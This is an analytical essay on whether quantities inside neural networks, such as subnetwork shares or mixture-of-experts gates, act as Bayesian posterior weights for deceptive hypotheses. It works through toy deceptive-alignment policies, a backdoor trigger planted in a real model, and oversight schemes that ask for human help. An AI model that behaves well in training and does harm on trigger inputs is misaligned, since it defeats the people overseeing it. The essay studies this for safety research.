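# What inside a neural network could count as the posterior weight of a hypothesis

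## Posterior weight in a mixture of hypotheses

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior weight of a hypothesis is its probability after an update on the data. A Bayesian mixture is a predictor that averages the predictions of several hypotheses, each in proportion to its weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) use such weights in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* to reason about harmful behaviour in artificial intelligence (AI), as do the contributors to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum discussion of that paper. An ordinary neural network, however, contains no list of hypotheses. Training produces billions of numbers, none of them labelled with a hypothesis. Before asking which quantity in a network could be a posterior weight, we therefore need to look at the Bayesian mixture, where the term has an exact meaning.

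### Bayes's rule and the mixture prediction

A hypothesis, in the sense needed here, is a complete rule that assigns probabilities to outputs given inputs. It has to cover every possible input, including inputs that nobody has tried yet. Each hypothesis starts with a prior, which is its probability before any data arrive. Its likelihood is the probability that it gave to the outputs that then occurred. Bayes's rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

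posterior weight of h = (prior of h × likelihood of h) / (sum of these products over all hypotheses)

When more data arrive the same step repeats, with the old posterior as the new prior. At any point the mixture's probability for an output y on an input x is

P(y | x) = w₁p₁(y | x) + w₂p₂(y | x) + …

where wᵢ is the current weight of hypothesis i and pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to y.

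Suppose a mixture contains two rules for answering questions, each with a weight of 0.5. The good rule gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the poor rule gives it 0.3, so the mixture gives it 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. After one question is shown with its correct answer, each rule's weight is multiplied by the probability the rule gave that answer. Dividing the products, 0.45 and 0.15, by their sum, 0.6, gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The mixture then gives the correct answer to the next question a probability of 0.75. A second example moves the weights to 0.9 and 0.1.

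The ratio between the two weights is easier to follow than the weights themselves. Each example multiplies it by 0.9/0.3, so it goes from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio between a probability and its complement), each example adds ln 3, or about 1.1. The ratio form of Bayes's rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* shows that data can change the relative weight of two hypotheses only through the ratio of their likelihoods.

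The log loss of a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves that a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most −ln of that hypothesis's prior, no matter how much data there is. For the good rule above, the limit is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Guarantees like this make the mixture attractive as an idealized picture of machine learning, a use that Sterkenburg examines critically.

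### What a transformer computes

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation as a series of additions. The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, a feedforward block transforms the vector at each position separately, and each block adds its result to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. In Gaperon-8B, the mid-sized model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun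 and colleagues, 2026), the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per position and runs through 32 layers.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

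If there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 12 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits matters.

To produce text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again on the longer input (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*).

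Training sets the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters. The correct next token in the training text is known, so the training program can compute the log loss. Gradient descent then computes how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. Many such steps produce a single setting of the parameters, without ever multiplying a prior by a likelihood.

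### An honest and a deceptive policy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) used the term deceptive alignment for a trained system that has an objective other than the one training rewards, and that scores well in training to prevent training from changing that objective. Once the system no longer needs good scores, it is likely to stop behaving as trained and pursue its own objective.

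Calculating with weights requires only a description of each hypothesis's behaviour. A policy is a hypothesis whose outputs are actions. Let H be an honest policy and D a deceptive one. They give identical probabilities on every input except a small class of marked inputs, such as requests dated later than anything in the training data. Marked inputs never occur in training but make up 1 in 10,000 inputs after release. On a marked input, H acts harmfully with probability one in a million and D with probability 0.99.

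Suppose the good rule in the earlier example was really these two policies, and its prior of 0.5 splits into 0.495 for H and 0.005 for D. Training then runs as follows.

| Training examples seen | Weight of poor rule | Weight of H | Weight of D | Ratio of H to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 99 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.7425 | 0.0075 | 99 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.891 | 0.009 | 99 to 1 |
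| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.98998 | 0.0100 | 99 to 1 |

The weight of D doubles because D predicts the training examples correctly, while the poor rule's weight falls toward zero. H and D give each training example the same probability, so each example multiplies the ratio of their weights by 1. The ratio therefore stays at its prior value however many examples there are, and only a marked input could change it.

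The relative weights of H and D therefore depend only on the prior. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda mention one possible prior, in which each extra bit of program length halves a policy's weight. Under that prior, a ratio of 99 to 1 means the program for D is between six and seven bits longer than the program for H. That difference is very small, and a different programming language could easily reverse it.

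### Network A and Network B

Two toy networks can implement D in different ways. Network A averages the policies on every input, with a weight of 0.99 on H and 0.01 on D. It is a Bayesian mixture by construction, so the posterior weight of D is 0.01. Network B has a switch that runs H on unmarked inputs and D on marked ones.

On a marked input, the probability that Network A acts harmfully is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0099

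and nearly all of it comes from D. For Network B the probability is 0.99. A million inputs after release would include about 100 marked ones, on which A would commit about one harmful act on average and B about 99. Yet the two networks have the same training loss to the last digit, and so would a network that ran H alone, because all of them give the same outputs on every input that training contains.

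Because H and D agree on unmarked inputs, network B, which runs H on those inputs and D on the rest, gives the same outputs as D everywhere. Judged by its complete input-output rule, B is the deceptive hypothesis with a weight of 1, even though it runs D on only one in 10,000 inputs. This reading is also the closer of the two to what Hubinger and colleagues meant, since they use "misaligned optimizer" for the network as a whole and warn against picturing it as a subagent inside the network.

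Something like Network B exists in harmless form. The makers of Gaperon-8B planted a three-word Latin trigger in its training text, and Kulumba and colleagues found that adding the trigger to an English text switched the model's output to French 98.9% of the time. Four other orders of the three words worked more than 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked about 70% of the time, so a switch can respond to more inputs than its designers intended. Unlike B, whose training data included no marked inputs, Gaperon-8B was trained on text containing its trigger and was rewarded for switching to French.

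### One draw or many

For a single action, averaging H and D is the same as choosing a policy at random, with odds of 99 to 1, and letting it act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) notes this equivalence. A series of actions can continue in two ways, with very different risks.

Network A might redraw its policy on every occasion. The weight of D is then 0.01 each time, whatever happened before, and the probability of a series of actions is a product of averages:

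[0.99 p_H(y₁) + 0.01 p_D(y₁)] × [0.99 p_H(y₂) + 0.01 p_D(y₂)] × …

Over 100 marked inputs the chance of at least one harmful act is 1 − (1 − 0.0099)^100, or about 63%.

Alternatively, A might condition on its own past actions, applying Bayes's rule to them as it would to any other data. The probability of the series is then an average of products:

0.99 p_H(y₁)p_H(y₂)… + 0.01 p_D(y₁)p_D(y₂)…

This is the same as drawing H or D once at the start and using it for every input. The probability of drawing D is 0.01, and D is then almost certain to do harm on at least one of 100 marked inputs. H adds a probability of about one in 10,000, so the total probability of harm is about 1%.

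Under conditioning, if A acts harmlessly on the first marked input, the weight of D falls from 0.01 to about 0.0001, because D had only a 1% chance of acting that way. If A acts harmfully, the weight of D rises to 0.9999 and nearly every later marked input also leads to harm. Conditioning and redrawing produce the same average number of harmful acts, 0.99 per run of 100 marked inputs. Redrawing spreads these acts thinly over most runs, while conditioning concentrates them in about one run in a hundred, which contains about 99. If a single harmful act would be a catastrophe, redrawing is far worse. If people can notice the first harmful act and stop the system, conditioning gives them less warning before that act, but stopping the system then prevents much more harm.

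Ortega and colleagues argue that an agent should not treat its own actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true. In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and an imitator has a model of an expert who always knows which box to open. The imitator lacks the expert's knowledge, so it picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its pick, it concludes that the prize must be in that box, since the expert would have opened only the right one. It should instead treat its pick as an intervention from outside, which leaves the weights unchanged and the odds even. Cohen and colleagues' imitator likewise updates its weights only on the demonstrator's actions, never on its own. For Network A, sound inference of this kind means redrawing, which gives the 63%.

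A plain language model has no such safeguard. Its input includes its own words as well as other people's, and there is some evidence that it conditions on its own words as data. Shanahan and colleagues discuss the game of twenty questions, with a model as the player who thinks of an object. The model does not fix an object at the start. Its answers are consistent with those it has already given, but if the user regenerates the final reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Earlier answers in the conversation narrow the set of possible objects, and each new sample is drawn from those that remain. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of the game that shows students this behaviour.

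Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of past actions directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running sum over many turns, looking up each number in a supplied dictionary, and replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also cites this difference. So conditioning on past actions is not a fixed property of language models. The experiment shows only the direction of the effect. A true mixture of H and D would have to shift the ratio of their weights by a factor of about 100 after each harmless act on a marked input, and a drop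 in addition accuracy does not show whether a network follows such a rule.

A model normally cannot condition on its actions in earlier, separate conversations, because they are not in its input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave five safety-trained models the same 313 harmful requests, sampling each reply separately. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful reply. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful reply. The formula for redrawing applies here. If each reply has a probability ε of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n is 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

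Rare harmful replies don't prove that a network is a mixture, because a single policy can also be random, as H is with its one chance in a million. But the experiment settles which figure applies to Network A in ordinary use. If its 100 marked inputs arrive in 100 separate conversations, the chance of harm is about 63%, even if A conditions perfectly on its own actions within each conversation. The chance is 1% only if all 100 arrive in a single conversation, or if a memory carries A's past actions from one conversation to the next.

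## What the argument about deception requires of a weight

Network A gives the deceptive policy D a weight of 0.01 by definition. For a real system, someone has to argue for such a number, and people have tried to do so in two ways. One argument starts from an idealized learner that keeps many hypotheses and must decide which to trust. The other assumes that a large network already consists of many smaller ones, some of them deceptive. Both arguments use the weight to reach a conclusion about harm, and their steps show what a quantity inside a network would have to do to count as that weight.

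### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues designed a learner that imitates a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job. The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator and updates their weights whenever the demonstrator acts. It is more cautious than a plain mixture, which would act on the weighted average of the models.

The imitator first ranks the models by weight and selects a top set. A model is in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. For each possible action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. The imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator with the leftover probability.

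Suppose the demonstrator follows the honest policy H, training has left H with a weight of 0.99 and D with 0.01, and α is 0.001. Both models are in the top set. They agree on unmarked inputs, so the imitator acts alone. On a marked input, the lowest probability that either model gives the harmful act is one in a million (from H), and the lowest for the harmless act is 0.01 (from D). The imitator therefore asks for help about 99% of the time. The chance of harm is about two in a million, counting the demonstrator's own errors, compared with 0.0099 under the plain mixture. Once the demonstrator has acted harmlessly, the weight of D drops to about 0.0001 and D leaves the top set.

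The method fails if the true model has too little weight. If the weights are swapped, so that D has 0.99 and H has 0.01, and α is 0.02, then H misses the top set and the imitator follows D. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight, and they recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below w. They can offer no general guidance on estimating w. They also assume that the true model is on the list, which they call infeasible in many real settings.

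Their other theorems show that requests for help become rarer over time, and that events which would be very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. These results are about limits and are weak for ordinary numbers. For a single decision between two actions, with α at 0.001 and a prior of 0.495 on H, the bound on harm drops below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about 10^−2,100.

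In practice the imitator can do much better than its guarantees. Cohen and colleagues simulated an imitator that learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the human agent. A client would quit once the recommendations had clearly stopped matching that client's tastes. Over 32,768 time steps the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and in 20 runs no client quit. However, none of the models was built to deceive. They were all fixed tables of preferences, so the differences between them appeared early and kept appearing often.

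### How many questions deceptive hypotheses can force

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* includes a hard case, proposed by one contributor, in which the wrong models do hide their differences. There are N hypotheses about the demonstrator, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, all but one of the bad hypotheses agree with the correct one, and the remaining one predicts that the correct action would be catastrophic. The learner can't tell which kind of decision it faces, so it has to ask for help every time. If the hypotheses start with equal weights of 1/N, the number of questions is 1 divided by the prior of the correct hypothesis.

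That rate is much worse than the one for a mixture's log loss, which grows only with the logarithm of 1 over the prior. One of the paper's authors replied that early learning should be far quicker than in the hard case. If the first observation is a whole paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more weight than the truth will probably have predicted something else. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, halving the number each time leaves only the truth after 10 observations, while removing one rival at a time takes 1,023. Learning slows when the only rivals left are treacherous models, which could predict correctly but err on purpose, each at its own moment. By then the important quantity is the truth's weight relative to that of the treacherous models, and the huge number of merely mistaken models no longer matters. The author also expected many treacherous models to pick the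 same moments, since some moments suit treachery better than others, so a single question would expose many of them at once.

Another contributor turned this comparison into an algorithm. It assumes that every hypothesis is deterministic, that the only actions are 0 and 1, that the true hypothesis has a prior of at least δ, and that all malign hypotheses together have a prior of at most ε. The learner discards every hypothesis with a prior below δ. On each round it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and does the same for 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if the other total is zero, the learner outputs the action with the larger total; otherwise it asks.

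Outputting an action with a lead of more than ε is safe on these assumptions, because removing all the malign hypotheses could not reverse the lead. The number of questions also has a limit. While the surviving weight is still much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight. This can happen about log(1/ε) times. After that, a weight of roughly ε remains, each further question removes at least one hypothesis, and each hypothesis weighs at least δ. That leaves room for about ε/δ more questions, and the total is about

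log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this comes to about 17 (using base-2 logarithms). The contributor who posed the hard case expected the ratio to be squared when the demonstrator acts partly at random, because a treacherous model could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making one obvious error.

So the result depends on ε/δ, the weight of all malign hypotheses relative to the weight of the true one. The same contributor thought there was a significant probability of this ratio being 2^100 or more, which would make the method useless. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of program length, the malign hypotheses would need a combined advantage of only 100 bits to reach that ratio, or about a dozen characters of program text.

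A malign hypothesis might have such an advantage because it could need fewer bits to locate the learner's data. Every hypothesis about the world must also say where in that world the data come from, and this takes extra bits. If a malign hypothesis describes a simulation whose inhabitants want to influence the learner, their motives already help to explain why the data come from a place where an attack would be useful to them. The algorithm's designer suggested a prior that gives every hypothesis a generous allowance for locating the data, which would cancel the advantage. The other contributor replied that this prior would probably have further flaws for an attacker to exploit. The designer answered that most flaws would change ε and δ in similar ways, but nobody in the exchange had a method for measuring either number.

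### One hypothesis or many

Even a known ratio would help only if the learner kept a set of hypotheses. The contributor who worried about 2^100 also thought that searching for a neural network resembles searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms would probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Running the others too, so that they could disagree with it, might multiply the compute needed to run the system by ε/δ.

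With the toy policies, a mixture's chance of harm on a marked input rises in proportion to the weight of D. If the learner instead runs only the most probable hypothesis, the chance stays at one in a million while D weighs less than H and jumps to 0.99 once D weighs more, so D would never run at a weight of 0.01.

The algorithm's author replied that an efficient learner can consider several hypotheses without running them all. A malign hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm, and it has to consider at least two possibilities, its own hypothesis and the true one, to attack at the right moment. The objector answered that comparing a short list of hypotheses is much easier than maintaining a probability distribution wide enough to include the truth. The author conceded that anything said about neural networks was speculation, but suggested training a population of networks from different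 random starting points, or training a second network to make the opposite prediction and comparing how easily the two learn. In both proposals, each trained network would supply only one hypothesis.

### Subnetworks as lottery tickets

If one network did contain many hypotheses, they might be its subnetworks. A subnetwork is what remains of a network after most of its connections have been removed. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed and *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* quotes, holds that a large network with random initial parameters contains some subnetworks, called "winning tickets", that can be trained in isolation to about the same accuracy as the whole network in a similar number of steps. The post also describes the network as a weighted combination of a huge number of subnetworks, and says that training finds the promising ones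 and lowers the weight of the rest.

Abram Demski drew a worrying conclusion from this picture in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. Given the actual training procedure, T, a clever attacker could construct another, T′, whose network behaves nearly the same as T's on everything in T but harmfully on some other inputs. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data, suggests that this is feasible. If training only develops tickets that the network already holds, the ticket that makes T′ succeed must also be there at the start of T. Nothing in T would select against it, because it performs well on everything T contains.

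Demski devised the argument to discredit one version of the lottery ticket hypothesis because its conclusion seemed silly, but he later became less sure that it was silly. He aimed the argument at safety plans that start from a network without deception and try to keep it that way. If deceptive tickets are present from the beginning, these plans have no such network to start from.

A commenter objected that the ticket behind T′ may not be deceptive until T′ makes it so, just as an ordinary person may be open to brainwashing without being a sleeper agent. Demski thought this fitted the original lottery ticket hypothesis and removed the worry under that hypothesis. It fits less well with a stronger version, the "tangent space hypothesis". According to a comment on *Parsing Abram*, training under this version discards every ticket that scores less than perfectly and picks one of the rest at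 random.

The commenter's other objection was that deceptive tickets may be present but outnumbered by benign ones. Demski accepted this as a possible answer if the mathematics works out. That depends on how the tickets combine, as well as on how many there are of each kind. Suppose a network has a million equally good tickets, of which 10,000 behave like D and the rest like H. If the network averages their probabilities, it is Network A and acts harmfully on 0.99% of marked inputs. If training picks one ticket at random, 1% of training runs produce a network that acts harmfully on 99% of marked inputs. If the network follows the majority of tickets, harm is very rare.

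The lottery ticket hypothesis doesn't supply a combination rule either. It is about subnetworks trained in isolation, but in the full network, subnetworks share units whose responses don't simply add. For example, a common type of unit adds its two inputs, a and b, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If one subnetwork keeps only the connection from a and another keeps only the connection from b, the unit's output in the full network can differ from the sum of its outputs in the two subnetworks.

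| a | b | Output with a alone | Output with b alone | Output of the full unit | Weight on the first subnetwork that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | none |

No fixed pair of weights makes the full unit an average of its two parts. On the last row, no weights work, because an average of 2 and 2 can't be 4. Larger networks could still behave approximately like averages of some of their parts, but somebody would have to show this for the parts in question.

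In the discussion under Demski's post, a commenter considered a model with a "tiny probability or tiny part of deception" and admitted to not knowing exactly what that meant. The commenter expected that small updates could then lower the loss without making the model more deceptive, and might even make it less deceptive, since a model has to be fairly good at lying to gain from it. In a true mixture, D loses weight to H only if deception makes D's predictions less accurate. If D gives each correct answer 0.99 times the probability that H does, a thousand training examples multiply the ratio of D's weight to H's by 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If D's predictions match H's exactly, the ratio doesn't change, however small D's weight is.

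### Six conditions

These arguments put the weight to several uses, and each use makes a demand on it. A quantity in a network does the work of a posterior weight to the extent that it meets six conditions:

1. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1.
2. The network's output probabilities are the weighted average of the components' output probabilities.
3. New evidence changes the ratio of two weights by the ratio of their likelihoods.
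4. Changing the quantity changes the output as the formula for the mixture predicts.
5. Each component can be specified without reference to its weight.
6. The division into components and weights is unique enough for the purpose.

The first two requirements together justify inferring low risk from low weight. If D has weight w, the chance of harm on any input is (1 − w)p_H + w p_D, which is at most p_H + w. For Network A on a marked input, that limit is 0.010001 and the actual chance is 0.0099. The limit would not hold if weights could be negative or add up to more than 1. If the output were a majority vote or a switch, for example, instead of an average, the number attached to D could be small while the chance of harm was anywhere between 0 and 1.

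Cohen and colleagues' imitator uses the weights only to decide which models to consider. It does not act on the average, so it does not need the second condition. But it relies completely on the third, because evidence must be able to lower the weight of a model that has predicted badly. For H and D, one demonstration of harmless behaviour on a marked input should lower the log-odds of D by ln 100, or about 4.6. A quantity that falls by only 0.5 after such a demonstration fails this numerical test, because it moves in the right direction but by too little.

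The fourth condition separates a cause from a symptom. Suppose someone finds a number in Network A that is always 0.01 but that no later step of the computation uses. Changing it to 0.02 would have no effect on the output. But doubling the true weight of D would double the chance of harm on marked inputs, from 0.0099 to 0.0198, and setting it to zero would reduce the chance to one in a million. This distinction matters to anyone who hopes to make a network safer by reducing the weight, or who wants to know whether the number they have measured is the one the argument is about.

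A comment on *Parsing Abram* shows why the fifth requirement is needed. If deceptive agents are "in" a network just because one can view it as a giant mixture of computations, then a rock contains many deceptive agents too. Any large enough collection of possible computations will include deceptive ones, and an inventive enough observer can assign them a share of anything. The claim that a network contains deceptive agents has content only if the observer must say what the component does on every input before finding its weight. This is easy in Network A, where H and D are separate policies that one could run alone. For a subnetwork, the observer must state which connections it keeps and what it would output without the others, then check whether those outputs average to the network's own.

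### When the weights are unique

The sixth condition fails easily. Suppose a network outputs 1 with a probability of 0.3. It could be a mixture of a hypothesis that always outputs 1, with a weight of 0.3, and one that always outputs 0, with a weight of 0.7. It could also be an even mixture of two hypotheses that output 1 with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, which gives the same overall probability of 0.3.

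Network A has the same problem. It was described as a mixture of 99% H and 1% D. But if D′ is a policy that follows H with probability 0.98 and D with probability 0.02, then A is also an even mixture of H and D′. Half the weight then belongs to a policy that acts harmfully on about 2% of marked inputs. A can also be described as a single hypothesis, A itself, with a weight of 1. The expected harm is the same under all three descriptions, but "the weight of the deceptive hypothesis" could be 0.01, 0.5 or 1.

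Statisticians call a mixture identifiable if the probabilities of its outputs determine its weights and components, apart from their order. The problem has two versions, depending on whether the components are known.

If they are known, the weights are unique exactly when no component's predictions equal a combination of the others', where a combination may both add and subtract multiples. Otherwise some transfer of weight between components cancels out and leaves every output as it was. H and D are identical on every training input, so on those inputs any transfer between them cancels out. Training data could reveal their joint weight and never the split. A single marked input is enough to find the split, provided that one can read off the exact probability of harm:

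weight of D = (0.009901 − 0.000001) / (0.99 − 0.000001) = 0.01

Measuring the weight of a deceptive hypothesis from outputs therefore requires the inputs on which it deceives and a full description of what it does on those inputs.

If the components are unknown, a single output is never enough, as the example of 0.3 shows. Several outputs can be enough if the mixture draws one component and uses it for all of them. The table compares three mixtures of this kind, in which each component gives a 1 with its own fixed probability, independently of its earlier outputs.

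| Mixture | Chance of a 1 | Chance of two 1s in a row | Chance of three 1s in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 × "always 1" and 0.7 × "always 0" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 × "1 with probability 0.5" and 0.5 × "1 with probability 0.1" | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.063 |
| 0.2 × "1 with probability 0.7" and 0.8 × "1 with probability 0.2" | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.075 |
| Any of these, with a new draw for each output | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.027 |

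Two outputs in a row separate the first mixture from the others, and three separate all of them. For two components of this kind three outputs are always enough. Write m₁, m₂ and m₃ for the chances of one, two and three 1s in a row. The sum of the two unknown probabilities is then

s = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²)

and their product is s·m₁ − m₂. In the second row these come to 0.6 and 0.05, which only 0.5 and 0.1 satisfy, and the weights follow from m₁. In general, K components require 2K − 1 outputs.

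The last row shows that redrawing destroys this information. If Network A picks a policy afresh for each action, no number of its outputs can distinguish 1% of D from 50% of D′. If it conditions on its own actions, three outputs on marked inputs in one conversation would be enough in principle, but the probabilities are small, so an observer would need a very large number of conversations to estimate them.

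The calculation also assumes that a component's outputs don't depend on its earlier ones, but a hypothesis in general can be a rule that takes the whole history into account. Without some restriction, the mixture is always another admissible hypothesis and can be given all the weight. An observer who looks only at behaviour therefore has to add a restriction that the behaviour doesn't supply, such as requiring a deceptive hypothesis to do harm on at least 90% of marked inputs, which rules out D′. An observer who can look inside the network may be able to use its mechanism to choose between descriptions. Network A contains two policies and a stored 0.01, so a correct account of its mechanism would use that description rather than the others.

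The argument needs D's weight to be roughly, but not exactly, the same under every reasonable description of a network. If every such description gave D a weight between 0.008 and 0.012, we could reasonably call it about 1%. But if the weights ranged from 0.01 to 1, calling D "low-weight" would be meaningless.

### What the weight belongs to

A correct figure of 1% can also mislead if it is attached to the wrong thing, because three different things in this debate can have a weight.

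A network may represent a hypothesis about its input. To predict the next line of an email, a language model needs some estimate of whether the sender is honest, and it could give a probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that the sender is a fraud. Such an estimate can fully meet the first and third conditions. It can also meet the second when the task is to predict the email, because the best prediction is an average over the possible senders. But the network itself need not be deceptive. When the task is to act, the action could depend on the estimate in many ways. D might estimate the probability that it is still in training and do harm only when that estimate drops below 0.01. A small change in the estimate would then turn a harmless policy into a harmful one.

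A policy may also be part of the network, as D is in Network A. Its weight is then its share of control over the output, which one can look for in a single set of parameters. Demski intends tickets to be parts in this sense. Personas, the characters that a language model can simulate, are also parts in this sense if several of them shape the same answer.

Finally, the weight may belong to a whole network that training could produce. If one training run in a hundred ends in D and the others end in H, D has a probability of 0.01 before training starts, but the network is either D or H once a run has finished. Picking at random among tickets gives a probability of this kind, as does a posterior over the possible settings of a network's parameters.

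The last two are easy to confuse because both can give D a 1% share, but they carry different risks. If D is a part of the network, as in Network A, the chance of harm over 100 marked inputs in separate conversations is 63%, because each conversation involves a new draw. If D is a possible result of training, the chance stays at about 1%, because the only draw took place during training. But if that draw produced D, every copy of the network that the developer has released is harmful.

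The remedies differ too. A developer who suspects a deceptive part can try to find it and lower its weight. A developer who fears that the whole network is deceptive gains nothing from looking for a component with a weight of 0.01, because neither D nor H contains one. Testing the network on a single marked input would almost settle whether it is deceptive, if the developer knew which inputs were marked. Failing that, the developer could train several networks from different starting points and have any disagreement between them trigger a request for help, as disagreement between models does in Cohen and colleagues' imitator. At odds of 99 to 1, two independently trained networks would both be D in only one case out of 10,000.

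## Routing probabilities in networks built from experts

A mixture of experts is a neural network that contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a small gating network, or router, that computes a share for each expert from the input. These shares are called gates. They are usually non-negative and sum to 1, which makes them the most obvious candidates for posterior weights inside a network. The design is also very common. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, used it at the time of writing.

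### A gate that is a true mixing probability

In the designs that Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, set out to improve, the output was a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, and training compared that sum with the target. Each expert learned to cancel whatever error the others left, so a change in one expert changed the task of all the rest. Their alternative treats the gates as probabilities. The system picks one expert at random, and that expert has to supply the whole output. The probability of output y on input x is then

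P(y | x) = g₁(x)p₁(y | x) + g₂(x)p₂(y | x) + …

where gᵢ(x) is the gate of expert i. This is the mixture formula, except that the weights can vary with the input.

In a test on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, mixtures of four or eight very simple experts needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks to reach the same error. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with gates of effectively zero on all inputs, because the task didn't need them.

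Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, call the gates prior probabilities, because the network computes them before it knows the correct output. Once the output is known, Bayes's rule gives each expert a posterior share, its responsibility:

hᵢ = gᵢpᵢ(y | x) / (g₁p₁(y | x) + g₂p₂(y | x) + …)

In Network A, D has a gate of 0.01. After one harmful output on a marked input, its responsibility is

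0.01 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.9999

while its gate is still 0.01. Anyone who asks for D's weight in a network of this kind therefore has to say whether they mean its share before or after the output.

Jacobs (2008) shows in *Mixtures-of-Experts* that the log-likelihood changes with expert i's gating score at the rate hᵢ − gᵢ, the expert's responsibility minus its gate, so training raises the gate of an expert whose responsibility exceeds it. Suppose Network A learned its gates this way. On unmarked inputs, H and D predict equally well, so D's responsibility equals its gate and the gate stays at 0.01, as a posterior weight would. But one demonstration of harmless behaviour on a marked input should lower D's log-odds by 4.6. If training adjusts the gating scores directly, a gradient step lowers the log-odds by only about 0.02 times the learning rate, and the learning rate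 is usually far below 1.

Small gates are also slow to recover. In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) analyse two experts, where the one with a tiny gate ε has a steady advantage. Under gradient descent on the scores, the time that gate needs to rise back to a fixed level grows like 1/ε, whereas under Bayes's rule it would grow only like ln(1/ε). A gate of 0.0001 therefore takes about 100 times as long to recover as a gate of 0.01, while a posterior weight would take about twice as long.

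Even with unlimited training, the gate can settle at a different value from the posterior weight. The formula chooses an expert separately for each case, so the best gate reflects how often each expert is needed. Suppose the experts are the good and poor rules from the first example, which give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and 60% of the answers shown are correct. The best fixed gate is 0.5 for each rule, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Bayes's rule for complete hypotheses instead assumes that a single rule produced all the answers. After 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, it gives the good rule a weight of about 7 in a million, because that rule gives each wrong answer a probability of only 0.1.

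### Whole language models as experts

*Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) comes closer to a posterior weight. Each of its experts is a complete language model for one domain of text. To continue a text of unknown origin, the system averages the models' next-token probabilities, weighting each model by the posterior probability of its domain. It computes this posterior by Bayes's rule from a prior and the probability the model assigned to the text so far. A few models usually held nearly all the weight, as expected when likelihood ratios multiply with every token. *HDEE* (2025) uses the same kind of weights with a uniform prior.

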